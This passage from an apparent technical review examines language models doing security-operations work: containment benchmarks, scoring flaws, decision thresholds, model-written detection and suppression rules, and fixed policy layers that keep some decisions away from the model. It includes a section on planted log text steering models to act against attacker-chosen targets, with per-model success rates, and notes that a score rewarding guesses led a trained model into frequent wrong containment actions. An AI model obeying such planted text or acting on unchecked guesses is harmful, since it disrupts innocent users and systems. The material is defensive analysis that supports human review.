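The prompt may also have encouraged action, because it listed every containment tool and gave examples of its use. Barnes mentions 40 standard scenarios in one place and 20 in another, so some of the 40 episodes may repeat a scenario. Even if all 40 were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be wide, at 31% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45% and 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2's 82.5%.

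### What the "false positive rate" counts

The third column, which Barnes calls the false positive rate, is the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment action. A rate of 82.5% therefore does not mean that 82.5% of the actions were wrong. A model that took two correct actions and one wrong action in every episode would have a rate of 100%, although only a third of its actions were wrong.

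A separate measure, the ratio of wrong to correct containment actions, better describes the actions themselves. It was between 0.42 and 0.44 for all four models, or about three wrong actions in every ten. The conversion is approximate because the ratio is an average over episodes.

Counting by episode also makes an inactive model look accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest rate in the table partly because it contained nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes. It took at least one wrong action in 18 (72%) of the 25 episodes where it acted. The same calculation gives 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. With samples this small, these differences could be due to chance.

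Each of those 15 episodes contained a real attack, so none was a success. The scoring has no penalty for letting an attack continue. Barnes deliberately left that penalty out so that models would first learn to choose the right action, and warns that the total score isn't enough to judge whether a model is ready for use.

The total score has another weakness. A correct containment action earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5, with a limit on how many points a model can lose for each category of action. If a target has probability p of being hostile, acting on it has an expected score of

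p − 0.5(1 − p)

which is positive whenever p is above one in three. The limit makes further guesses cheaper still. DeepSeek 3.2 and GPT-5.2 received the highest scores, 3.45 and 3.07, even though they took wrong actions in more episodes than the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, at 2.37.

The four models had not trained on this score, so it can't explain their behaviour, but it could affect a model that does train on it. In a preliminary experiment, Barnes used the score to train Qwen3-4B, the small open model that Canale also trained. The trained model contained something in 75% of episodes. It took a wrong action in 70% and a correct one in only 47.5%, so in more than a quarter of all episodes it acted only on wrong targets.

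Every episode includes an attack, so the test doesn't show how often a model would take containment action after a false alarm, which is the more common situation in a real SOC. All four models also have successors, which need separate testing. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about later models. It gave 23 models copies of disks from ten hacked servers and asked for a report and a repair plan. Every model was better at finding problems than at planning repairs, and GPT-5.5 had a gap of 34.7 percentage points. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4% across both tasks. The plans mostly failed by leaving repairs unfinished, which is a different fault from acting against the wrong target, and no software carried them out.

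### Targets that the attacker chose

An attacker may want the SOC to respond. Isolating the company's own payment server can cause the disruption an attacker wants, or keep analysts busy while the attacker steals data elsewhere. An attacker can use the same log fields to make malicious activity look harmless or to falsely implicate a harmless machine.

All OpenSec scenarios contain planted text of this kind, at three levels of sophistication. The program records a violation when the model gives a tool a name or address that appeared only in the planted text.

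| Planted text | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious order | 0% | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Text that fits the context of the incident | 25% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Complex, for example in several steps or languages | 7% | 0% | 5% | 10% |

Text that fitted the situation worked best on every model, which agrees with the earlier result that a false note from a colleague misled gpt-4o-mini while direct orders failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the slowest to act and never followed the other two types of text, but it still followed text that fitted the situation 20% of the time, so being slow to act isn't enough to protect a model from convincing false evidence.

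These percentages are probably an upper limit on how often the attacker got to choose a containment target, because the published definition would count even searching the logs for a planted domain as a violation. A careful investigator may be right to run that search, whereas blocking the domain would be a misdirected response.

### Faster containment, fewer attacks contained

The argument for letting a model act at all is speed. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* compares automatic containment with human review in the same simulated company where Canale counted lost cases. Under the automatic policy, the system isolated the person, device or service at once if the model's verdict was "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8. It closed the alert if the verdict was "benign" and sent everything else to an analyst. Under the human-review policy, an analyst reviewed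 every alert.

| | Automatic policy | Human review of every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to containment | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 6 | 76 |

The automatic policy took 16 containment actions a day, and two of them targeted harmless activity that resembled an attack. In one example, the software isolated an engineer who was fixing a real outage, because the urgent repair involved unusual behaviour that looked suspicious.

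The analysts' delays in this comparison were simulated. A program drew them from a distribution based on working hours, so the 28.7-minute median depends on that distribution, and a SOC with a quiet night shift could be much slower or faster. The two medians also cover different sets of attacks. The 17 that the automatic policy contained may include more of the obvious ones, which analysts might also have handled quickly.

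The automatic policy lets the model both isolate systems and close alerts, though a SOC could allow one without the other. Canale counts the attacks the model closed among the policy's drawbacks. A SOC could instead let the model isolate systems in the clearest cases and send every other alert to an analyst, including those the model called benign. That should keep some of the speed and prevent the model from dismissing real attacks, but analysts would have to do most of the reviews that the automatic policy saves. Canale did not test this combination.

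A stricter policy, which required a confidence of 0.95, reduced wrong actions from 2 a day to 1.3, out of 14. The scored period lasted only a day and a half, so the count fell from three wrong actions to two, which is very weak evidence about whether a higher threshold helps.

The error rate would also look much worse with a realistic mix of alerts. Over the day and a half, the automatic policy took 24 actions. If the three wrong ones came from the 49 false alerts and the rest from the 65 real ones, the model acted on about 6% of false alerts and 32% of real ones. Apply those rates to the illustrative day from earlier, with 10 real alerts and 990 false ones:

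- actions against attacks: 10 × 0.32 ≈ 3
- actions against harmless activity: 990 × 0.06 ≈ 60

About 95% of the containment actions would then hit the wrong target. The real figure could be far lower, because the simulation deliberately includes harmless activity that looks like an attack, and many ordinary false alerts are easier to recognise. Still, a SOC can't use "2 wrong actions out of 16" to predict the error rate on its own network, where most alerts are false.

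### When acting is worth the risk

Acting on an alert makes sense if the damage it can be expected to prevent is greater than the damage it can be expected to cause. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, D the damage that containment prevents if it is, and C the damage that containment causes if it is harmless. The condition is

p × D > (1 − p) × C

or equivalently

p > C / (C + D)

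D is a net figure, because isolating a hacked server also interrupts whatever legitimate work it was doing.

In a hypothetical example, a model gives both a laptop and a payment server a 30% chance of being compromised. If neither is compromised, isolating the laptop wastes half a day of an employee's work, worth about $300, while isolating the server stops sales and costs $200,000.

| | Laptop | Payment server |
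|---|---|---|
| Damage prevented if hostile (D) | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Damage caused if harmless (C) | $300 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage prevented, p = 0.3 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected damage caused, p = 0.3 | $210 | $140,000 |
| Acting is worthwhile when p is above | 1.5% | 66.7% |

The software should isolate the laptop and leave the server running, even though the evidence is equally strong for both and an attack on the server would do more harm. It can't make both decisions if it applies a single confidence threshold to every target, such as the 0.8 in Canale's simulation. With that threshold, it would leave the laptop connected at 30% confidence and isolate some servers for which even 80% is too low.

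The probability has to refer to the target rather than the incident as a whole. In OpenSec, an attack was under way every time, so a model that was 100% certain of an attack would have been right. But that certainty would not justify blocking a second domain that merely appears in the same email. A single confidence for the whole incident therefore isn't the probability this condition requires, and models' stated confidence is also poorly calibrated.

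*AgentSOC* (2026), a proposed design for automated security operations, ranks possible responses by scoring each on how well it would contain the attack, its effect on the business and the cost of carrying it out.

### Is it safer to wait?

The calculation above compares acting with doing nothing, but a SOC can usually ask an analyst first. In that case, D should include only the damage the attacker would do while the analyst decides.

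In Canale's simulation, human review added about 20 minutes to the median response time. Suppose an intruder could do $1,000 of damage through the laptop in that time and $5,000 through the payment server. The threshold for isolating the laptop immediately rises from 1.5% to 23%, and the server's rises from 67% to nearly 98%. At a probability of 30%, isolating the laptop immediately is still barely worthwhile. Isolating the server should wait for human review unless the model's output puts the probability close to 100%.

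Practitioners disagree about whether delay or mistaken action is the greater risk. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that delay is riskier than a wrong verdict, because an administrator can unlock an account the next day. Another considered automated action too risky and doubted it was feasible. Both can be right, depending on the account. If software wrongly locks the accountant out at 02:14, she may never notice if someone restores her access before work. Locking out the engineer in Canale's example would prolong an outage. Locking an account that runs automated payments could be worse still, because no user would be there to notice the problem.

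How long a response can wait depends as much on the type of attack as on the target. Ransomware can encrypt systems or spread to others within a few minutes, so most of the damage may happen before an analyst opens the alert. An intruder quietly reading documents over several weeks will do little extra harm during a 20-minute delay, and an early block might alert them before the SOC knows what else they control.

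A SOC can also reduce the harm that mistakes cause. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system that would let the agent take only reversible actions without approval and would require it to write a script for undoing each one. The system would first try the command on a simulated copy of the network, to catch mistakes such as isolating the only server that translates domain names into addresses. This reduces C, but not to zero, because a customer who gave up on a failed payment may not return even if software restores the connection in seconds.

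### Choosing an action by predicting its effects

Another way to avoid bad responses is to make the model compare several before it recommends one. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu presented a method for this at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 68,000 incidents paired with suitable responses. Two larger models generated most of these from 500 examples recorded on a test network.

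When a new incident arrives, the software retrieves threat intelligence about it and the model proposes three actions. For each action, the model predicts how far that action would advance six stages of recovery: containing the attack, assessing its extent, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, strengthening the system and restoring services. The model then simulates the remaining steps until all six stages are complete, and repeats this three times. The software picks the action with the shortest average predicted recovery.

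Hammar and colleagues define a hallucinated action as one that leaves the expected remaining recovery time unchanged. The comparison removes such actions because they should lead to a longer predicted recovery, with all the original work still to be done.

The definition of a hallucinated action covers useless actions but not harmful ones. Isolating a healthy payment server could lengthen recovery, but by the exact wording it wouldn't count as hallucinated. The proof assumes that every action that isn't hallucinated shortens recovery by at least some amount, so it doesn't cover this kind of misdirected response. In practice, the comparison might still reject the action if the model predicts the disruption.

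The proof shows that the software will choose a useful action if at least one of the candidates is useful and

δ > 2η × J × (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest reduction in recovery time that any useful action achieves. J is the longest expected recovery time, and J′ is the longest that the model predicts. η measures the model's worst error in predicting what an action will do, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. The proof also assumes that there are enough simulated recoveries for their average to be accurate.

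This condition is very demanding. Suppose recovery takes at most 13 steps, the model predicts the same, and every useful action saves at least one step. Then η must be below 1 / (2 × 13 × 14), or about 0.003, so the model's predictions must be almost perfect. The method can still work if the condition isn't met, but the guarantee no longer applies.

All three candidates may also be useless. If each has an independent probability h of being hallucinated, the chance that all N are hallucinated is hᴺ. With h at 30% and three candidates, that is 2.7%. This estimate is too low if some incidents are much harder than others. If the model always fails on 30% of incidents and never on the rest, h is still 30% on average, but all three candidates will be useless 30% of the time.

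A SOC has to estimate h from a sample of the model's actions. With a sample of 30, the number Hammar and colleagues used, a 99% guarantee requires adding about 28 percentage points to the measured rate. A SOC that measured 20% could therefore rule out only rates above 48%, and the limit for three candidates would be about 11%.

The method improved results on logs from 25 staged attacks. Recovery took an average of 13.5 time units, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger models. The share of ineffective actions fell from 11.1% to 8.4%. Without the comparison of candidates, the small model's average recovery time rose to 20.9. The share of incidents from which the system never fully recovered hardly differed, at 3.0% and 3.3%.

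Each action in the test counted as one time unit, or two if it included unnecessary steps, whether it affected a laptop or a payment server. The results therefore measure how efficient the recovery was, not the damage from acting on the wrong target. Hammar and colleagues note that a SOC could add other factors, such as lost service, to the calculation, which would bring the method closer to the condition for acting.

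The method proposed by Hammar and colleagues would not solve the problem of planted evidence, because the same model proposes actions and predicts their effects from the same logs. If planted log entries lead the model to identify a payment server as the source of an attack on the rest of the network, it will probably also predict that isolating the server speeds up recovery. Hammar and colleagues present the method as support for human operators and consider human oversight necessary for critical decisions.

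## What can go wrong when a model's output becomes a lasting rule?

Turning a model's verdict on one alert into a rule extends it to every later event that matches the rule, often on thousands of machines. Suppose an attack raises three alerts and a model has a 35% chance of wrongly closing each one. If the mistakes were independent, the SOC would miss the attack about 4% of the time (0.35³), but a single suppression rule that matches all three alerts would make it miss the attack every time.

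The evidence behind a rule also tends to disappear. A closed alert keeps its details and the model's stated reason in its history, whereas a rule may contain only its conditions. An analyst who finds such a rule a year later can't tell which alerts led to it or whether the program it was meant for is still in use.

Rules can also match too much. A detection rule that matches ordinary traffic fills the queue with false alerts. If it also blocks what it matches, it repeats a misdirected response on every machine that receives the rule.

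### An exclusion by file name alone

In an invented company with 3,000 machines, a backup program runs on 12 file servers. Every night it reads thousands of files and uploads them to a storage provider, which sets off a detection rule for data theft. After 40 nights, analysts have closed 40 false alerts. A model reads this history and writes an exclusion:

```
SUPPRESS alert
WHEN  alert.rule = "Mass file read and upload"
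AND   file.name  = "backup.exe"
```

The exclusion stops the nightly alert, but anyone who saves a program to a disk can choose its name. An intruder who names a data-stealing tool `backup.exe` can now run it on any of the 3,000 machines and send files anywhere without raising this alert. The intruder could pick that name without knowing about the exclusion, because a backup program is an obvious disguise for a tool that copies files.

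Such disguises are common. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) ran malware in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. They labelled 21 of 45 test recordings as showing masquerading, or making something malicious look legitimate, for example through its name or location. All three models they tested (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2) missed it.

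Forty harmless alerts are also weak evidence for a permanent exclusion. If n cases contain no attack, the true attack rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 40 alerts, that is 7.5%. In the earlier example with a $100,000 miss, dismissal was worthwhile only below 0.075%. The SOC would need about 4,000 harmless alerts to get there by counting, or 11 years of nightly backups. The case for the exclusion therefore has to rest on what the SOC knows about the program. A narrower version uses that knowledge:

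```
SUPPRESS alert
WHEN  alert.rule  = "Mass file read and upload"
AND   file.signer = "Example Backup Ltd" (signature valid)
AND   file.path   = "C:\Program Files\ExampleBackup\backup.exe"
AND   host.group  = "file-servers"
AND   today      <= 90 days after approval
```

- The signer is the company whose digital signature the file carries. An intruder can copy a name in seconds, but would have to steal the company's signing key to forge the signature.
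- The path limits the exclusion to a folder where ordinary users normally can't save programs.
- The host group reduces the machines covered from 3,000 to 12.
- The expiry date makes the alerts return after 90 days unless someone renews the exclusion.

Over a year, the first version covers 3,000 machines for 365 days, or 1,095,000 machine-days. The second covers 12 machines for 90 days before it expires, or 1,080 machine-days, about a thousandth as many.

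Running both versions of the rule on past logs would not show which is safer, because both match the same 40 alerts and nothing else. They differ only on future events. If a model selects the simplest condition shared by all the false alerts, nothing in that data would lead it to choose the longer rule.

Even the narrow version hides some attacks. An intruder who takes over the genuine backup program could make it send the files to a different storage account, and every condition would still hold. Adding the expected destination as a condition would keep the exclusion from hiding this attack. Having the exclusion close matching alerts is also safer than stopping the SIEM from raising them, because someone can search the closed alerts later.

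People write broad exclusions too. Elastic's published query has a similar weakness because it ignores who is logging in. A model could write many more such exclusions in a day than a person could, each with a plausible explanation.

### Harmless values in a list of indicators

Many detection rules begin with a threat report. Software extracts the indicators, a model drafts a rule from them, and a program checks the syntax. The SOC then tests the rule on past logs and deploys it. A mistake in extracting the indicators can pass the syntax check, because a rule that blocks the wrong address can still be well formed.

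In *Proactively Detecting Threats*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) gave six models the text of web pages about threats and asked whether a particular address or domain on each page was an indicator of compromise. The test set contained 251 malicious values and 52 harmless ones.

| Model | Malicious values recognised (of 251) | Harmless values called malicious (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 251 | 11 |
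| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 246 | 16 |
| Llama 70B | 251 | 18 |
| Llama 8B | 214 | 23 |
| Qwen3 30B | 170 | 31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 239 | 51 |

Of the values that Gemini 1.5 Pro called malicious, 95.8% were malicious. This figure, its precision, is high partly because 83% of the values in the test set were malicious. A program that called every value malicious would have a precision of 82.8%, slightly better than Qwen3 32B's 82.4%. If a report contained 10 malicious values and 90 harmless ones, a model with Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rates would call all 10 malicious, along with about 19 of the harmless ones. These are older models, and the test set had only 52 harmless values, so the models' ranking matters less than the kinds of mistake they made.

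Some mistakes came from where a value appeared. The models flagged an address from a page's "Further Reading" section, which was not evidence of a compromise. They also had trouble with domain registrars, which appear in reports because criminals register domains with them. Other errors seem to have come from the value's name. For example, the models flagged the GitHub page for a project called TrueSightKiller. Programmers use GitHub to share code, and if the next step kept only the domain, the resulting rule would block the site for every programmer in the company.

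Vasan and colleagues set a harder task than extracting indicators from a published report, whose author has already selected them. Their models had to pick out the indicators from raw sandbox recordings with thousands of events. The 45 recordings contained 1,472 labelled indicators. Claude Opus 4.8 found 365 of them but also listed 105 harmless values, a precision of 78%. GPT-5.5 reached 71% and GLM 5.2 reached 51%. The three models found only 25% to 31% of the labelled indicators.

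Simple rules were less precise than the models. One that listed every file, registry entry or other item the malware had created or modified found all the indicators but also included 2,115 harmless values. The models seem to have judged values by their appearance, so they missed ordinary-looking paths that the malware had changed in legitimate software folders.

Vasan and colleagues point out that once organisations share their indicators, missing an indicator loses one chance of detection, while a false indicator causes false detections in every organisation that blocks it. If 500 organisations blocked the 105 harmless values from Claude Opus 4.8, they would have 52,500 wrong entries between them. Correcting the original list would not remove those entries unless each organisation's software also processed the correction. By then, other feeds may have copied a harmless value, which makes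 it look independently confirmed even though nobody planted it.

A valid file format does little to ensure that the contents are correct. In another of their tests, the models converted analysts' findings into STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence. Standard software could read every file, but 14 of the 48 links that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote between items were unsupported or wrong, as were 29 of GPT-5.5's 67 and 35 of GLM 5.2's 73. Some links connected a file hash to the wrong program. A company that blocked the hash because of such a link could block a legitimate administration tool while believing that it was blocking malware.

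### Three systems that draft rules

*Using LLMs to Automate Threat Intelligence Analysis Workflows in Security Operation Centers* (Tseng, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to automate this work without human intervention. GPT-4 read each report several times, a few sentences at a time. The software kept only the indicators that came up often enough, then compared them with Windows and Linux documentation to remove mistakes. GPT-4 proposed over 2,900 indicators from more than 50 reports, and the software kept about 2,300.

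The software then wrote regular expressions, which are patterns that match many similar pieces of text. It separated the parts of an indicator that an attacker can't easily change, such as the name of a Windows program, from those that an attacker can, such as the name of a malicious file. The `backup.exe` exclusion ignores this distinction. A testing program then returned any invalid pattern to GPT-4 until the syntax was correct. Tseng and colleagues report that the system missed only 3% of the indicators that people had found by hand, but they don't report testing its roughly 2,200 patterns on logs.

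Later systems run the rules they write. *RulePilot* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns a plain-language description into a search rule for Splunk, a widely used SIEM. The model plans the steps and writes each one in a simplified notation, then converts the notation into Splunk's language. Splunk checks the syntax and runs the rule, and the agent revises it if the results don't fit the description. Writing a rule this way with GPT-4o took 78 seconds and cost 6 cents, compared with 12 seconds and about a cent in a single attempt.

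*GenTI* (Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) drafts rules for Snort and Suricata, programs that inspect network traffic and can block it. Its 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 200,000 existing rules. The system replays attack traffic and harmless traffic against each draft and sends the model feedback until the results meet set thresholds. It rejects any rule that fails a final check of its syntax, logic or false alarms.

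| | Tseng and colleagues | RulePilot | GenTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Text patterns for SIEM rules | Splunk search rules | Network rules that alert or block |
| Syntax check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test on attacks | None reported | 229,968 log entries from 61 simulated attack tests | Public recordings of malware traffic |
| Test on harmless activity | None reported | Other events in the same logs | Replayed harmless traffic |
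| Main result | 3% of indicators missed | Recall from 21% to 100%, depending on the type of attack | 87.4% of unseen attacks detected, with a 2.3% false positive rate |

RulePilot's results varied widely by type of attack. For four types, including the first break-in and communication with the attacker's server, its rules found every malicious log entry and nothing else. For theft of login details, they raised no false alarms but found only 45% of the malicious entries. For attempts to gain higher privileges, they found only 21% of the malicious entries, and 40% of the entries they flagged were harmless. One description behind this poor result explained how an attack worked without naming the behaviour to look for, and the model didn't supply the missing knowledge. GPT-4o without the agent found none of the malicious entries.

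GenTI's extra training and checks nearly doubled its detection of unseen attacks, from about 45% to 87.4%, while false positives fell from 8.5% to 2.3%. These figures are uncertain because Hadi and colleagues give two values for several results, including 87.4% and 88.4% for unseen attacks and 98.2% and 94.2% for known ones. Only 89.5% of the model's rules loaded without correction, compared with 81.2% of GPT-4o's. A rule that fails to load is less dangerous than many other faults, provided someone reads the error message.

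### Why a rule can pass its tests and still fail

The *RulePilot* paper includes a rule that, as printed, would never raise an alert. The paper presents it as a good example, next to a worse rule that GPT-4o wrote alone. The rule is meant to find an intruder who creates a new login on Amazon's cloud service and then uses it within five minutes. It first groups the records by event name, so each row has only one event name. It then keeps only the rows whose event name is both "CreateLoginProfile" and "ConsoleLogin", a condition no row can meet.

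This may be a mistake in preparing the figure, but the rule looks reasonable and experts reviewed the comparison. Changing "AND" to "OR" would remove the impossible condition but barely change a score based on textual similarity, and much of RulePilot's evaluation used such scores. GenTI's evaluation used a similar measure, the share of a rule's fields that match an expert's version, and GenTI averaged 87.2%. A rule with seven of eight fields right would score 87.5%, even if the eighth was a wrong port number that prevented the rule from ever matching.

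Rules that match the known samples can still miss the next variant. Tseng and colleagues give the example of a report describing malware saved as `spools.exe` in a folder shared by all users of the computer. A rule for that exact name and folder finds this sample but misses the same program under another name. A rule for any program in the folder would catch the renamed version, but also any harmless software saved there.

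It is easy to make a pattern too general, because attackers use ordinary parts of Windows. Tseng and colleagues found that many reports mention the AppData folder, where legitimate programs keep their files, and a registry entry that starts programs when the computer starts. A pattern that kept only those stable parts would be valid and match every sample, but it would also match a lot of normal software.

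A rule has to be tested on harmless activity similar to that of the company where it will run. RulePilot's logs came from one Windows 10 virtual machine used to simulate attacks, so they lacked ordinary company activity such as accounting work, nightly backups or engineers repairing an outage. Suppose nearly all of those 229,968 entries were harmless and a rule matched none of the harmless ones. By the same 3/n calculation, the rule could still produce up to about five false matches a day in Canale's simulated company, which generates 415,000 events a day, and a hundred such rules could produce up to about 500.

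If GenTI's 2.3% false positive rate applied to individual connections, a network with a million harmless connections a day would get 23,000 false matches. A rule that blocks traffic would interrupt those connections.

A rule can also change when a company moves to another SIEM. RulePilot can translate rules between Splunk's language and Microsoft's. In a test of 30 translated rules, the simpler ones returned exactly the right logs, while those that combined several sources of data had a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 91.3%. A company would therefore have to test its rules again after such a move.

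Wang and colleagues conclude that people must still validate the rules before deployment, because the models had difficulty with field names and conditions. The privilege rules show that running a rule once isn't enough to validate it, because someone also has to know what it should have found.

### Removing a rule that only looked redundant

Old rules accumulate, and several may raise alerts for the same event. *RuleGenie* (Shukla, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to find these overlaps. It turns each rule into a vector and picks the five most similar rules. The model then compares the rule with each of the five on coverage, likely false alarms and speed, and recommends keeping both, merging them or keeping only the better one.

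Human analysts judged 94.7% of the recommendations for existing rules in Sigma, a general rule format, to be correct, but only 72.6% of those for Splunk rules. The recommendations came from Qwen-2.5-14B, a model that a company can run on its own hardware. Accuracy depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. In one test, a single prompt produced correct recommendations 25% of the time, while a prompt that led the model through the comparison in steps did so 81.8% of the time.

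A model can wrongly recommend keeping, merging or removing a rule. Wrongly removing a rule has the same effect as adding a suppression rule, because an alert that would have appeared no longer does. Shukla and colleagues warn that using similarity alone could remove rules with unique value and leave blind spots, so they added the language model. Their evaluation relied on analysts' judgement, and they did not report replaying attacks to see whether any detections disappeared.

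One of their examples shows how hard it can be to judge whether a rule is redundant. A rule that flags an unusually high number of machine shutdowns on Amazon's cloud seems redundant when another rule covers all cloud providers. Suppose the broader rule adds the providers together, and an engineer normally shuts down 100 machines a day on Microsoft's cloud and none on Amazon's. If an intruder uses her account to shut down 20 Amazon machines, the total rises only to 120. The broader rule might not flag that, but the Amazon rule would.

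Some redundancy is useful even when two rules cover the same attack. In Canale's test against a persistent attacker, two attacks stayed visible only because each had raised a second alert. If a SOC removes every overlapping rule, the triage model has fewer chances to recognize an attack.

The public collections that RuleGenie analysed contained few redundant rules. Among the existing Splunk rules, 23 of 1,540 (1.5%) were redundant, though a company that has added rules for years without tidying them may have many more. Before removing a rule flagged as redundant, a cautious SOC could let it run for a few months without raising alerts and record any match that the remaining rule missed. Shukla and colleagues designed RuleGenie to advise a person, but they list applying its recommendations automatically as future work.

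### Faulty detection content on millions of machines

Automatically distributed detection content has caused widespread crashes before, though no language model was involved. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent faulty detection content to its software on customers' Windows machines. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the new content required the software to examine 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected.

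CrowdStrike withdrew the content after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the machines that had already crashed, and many had to be fixed by hand. The content had passed an automatic validator, which itself contained an error. Earlier content of the same type had worked because it accepted anything in the twenty-first position, so the software never had to read that position and the earlier successes didn't test the part that failed.

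CrowdStrike had not released this kind of content in stages, and it introduced staged releases afterwards. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected machines and the company had waited long enough to notice the crashes, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A SOC can also introduce model-written rules in stages. It can run a new detection rule on past logs, then let the rule record matches without raising alerts or blocking anything, then turn it on for a small group of machines.

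Staged release works well for errors that cause complaints, such as crashes and blocked websites. It does little to catch a bad exclusion, because the first group of machines will produce fewer alerts, as intended. To test the `backup.exe` exclusion, the SOC would have to create the event that it might wrongly hide. For example, someone could put a harmless test program with that name on an ordinary laptop and have it read and upload a few thousand dummy files. The first version of the exclusion would hide the alert, but the narrower version should let it appear because the program's signer, path and host group would not match.

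An expiry date prompts the SOC to repeat the test, but only if renewal isn't automatic. A model asked to renew the exclusion might note that it had caused no trouble for 90 days. That would be poor evidence, because nobody had read the alerts it closed. It would be better to check where those alerts came from and whether the program that set them off was still the company's backup software.

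## Which decisions can fixed software limits keep from the model?

Tests and expiry dates limit the damage from a bad rule after a model has written it. A SOC can also use a policy layer, which is fixed code that doesn't learn, to set in advance which of the model's decisions may take effect. The policy layer can withhold a decision from the model entirely, such as whether to close a high-risk alert, or let the model decide only under stated conditions.

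The most thoroughly measured policy layer is in the pipeline that *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* recommends. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
function triage(alert):
    if alert.has_rare_severe_signal:
        send_to_analyst(alert)
    else if alert.risk >= 0.9:
        send_to_analyst(alert)
    else:
        answer = ask_model(alert)
        if answer.verdict == "benign" and answer.confidence >= 0.9:
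            close(alert)
        else:
            send_to_analyst(alert)
```

The first two branches never call the model. A rare, severe signal has a score of at least 0.9 and comes from a rule that fires fewer than five times a day, such as a rule that detects a program breaking out of its isolated environment. The model can close only the remaining alerts, and only with a confident "benign" verdict. If the software can't read the model's answer, the alert goes to an analyst. Elastic also runs fixed queries before its model, but those queries close alerts, whereas these two branches can only keep them open.

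### Three alerts

The risk score comes from detection rules and statistical baselines, before any language model sees the alert. Each suspicious event has a weight:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here s is the event's severity score and f is the number of times a day that its rule fires, so a rule that fires often counts for less. The software then updates the risk r of the person, device or service involved:

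new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

The risk halves every six hours. A signal also adds 40% of its weight to directly linked people, devices and services, so one attack often raises several alerts.

Suppose an engineer's account uses an emergency privilege when there is no emergency. The rule that detects this has a score of 0.8 and fires once a day, which gives it a weight of 0.73. The account then reads a database it has never used, which has a weight of 0.67. The combined risk is 1 − 0.27 × 0.33, or 0.91.

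The accountant's login at 02:14 produces weaker signals. Suppose the new address has a weight of 0.4 and the unusual hour a weight of 0.5. Her risk is then 0.70, the lowest value at which the pipeline raises an alert. In a third case, a new backup program uploads thousands of files, and the risk is 0.80.

| Alert | Risk | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency privilege, then a new database | 0.91 | Not asked | Analyst |
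| The accountant's login | 0.70 | Benign, confidence 0.94 | Closed |
| New backup program | 0.80 | Benign, confidence 0.85 | Analyst |

With these invented scores, the policy layer doesn't protect the accountant from the model's mistake, because her alert was below the risk limit and the model was highly confident. The harmless backup takes up an analyst's time because the model judged it correctly but wasn't confident enough.

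### What the complete pipeline achieved

Canale ran the pipeline on three simulated two-day periods containing 209 attacks. The detection stage found 127 of them. Of those, 102 reached analysts whatever the model answered, and the other 25 depended on its verdict. With Gemini 4 as the model, all 25 reached analysts, and false positives fell from 17.8 a day to 5.8.

Gemini 4 still made many mistakes on individual alerts. The pipeline called it 482 times, and 395 of those calls were for alerts that showed events from an attack. It closed 109 of these alerts. None of the attacks was dismissed entirely, because each had another alert that stayed open.

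This redundancy creates work for the analysts, who received about 124 alerts a day at the simulated company of 200 people. Most of these alerts concerned attacks that other alerts also revealed. A real company would have far fewer attacks and therefore fewer duplicates. Merging related alerts into one incident would also help, but Canale did not build that step.

Pipelines without the policy layer kept fewer attacks. One sent rare, severe signals to analysts and let Gemini 4 judge everything else. It kept 43% of all attacks, compared with 61% for the recommended pipeline. Another let flash-lite judge every alert and kept 33%. Both left about three false positives a day, roughly half as many as the recommended pipeline. However, they used a simpler detection stage that didn't spread risk between linked accounts and devices, so the differences can't all be attributed to the policy layer.

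A fairer comparison comes from an ablation, which adds or removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes. Canale replayed the same alerts and the models' recorded answers with and without the limits, for Gemini 4 and two versions of Qwen3-4B, the small model he trained. Counts marked "about" are calculated from his published averages.

| Model | Detected attacks lost without limits | Detected attacks lost with limits | False positives per day without limits | False positives per day with limits |
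|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised, one pass | about 22 | 15 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, one pass, then GRPO | about 5 | 4 | 6.9 | 7.5 |

(The replay differs from the original Gemini 4 run by one false alert, which is why it shows 6.0 false positives a day instead of 5.8.)

The limits kept Gemini 4 from missing four attacks but added 2.7 false positives a day. Nearly all of the 102 protected attacks would have reached analysts without the limits, because Gemini 4 would have left at least one alert from each attack open. The limits matter more if the model is worse than expected. They kept the weakest model in the table from missing about seven attacks, but it still missed 15.

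Better alerts made a larger difference than the limits. In one of the three periods, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks with the simpler detection stage and 67% in the recommended pipeline, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases.

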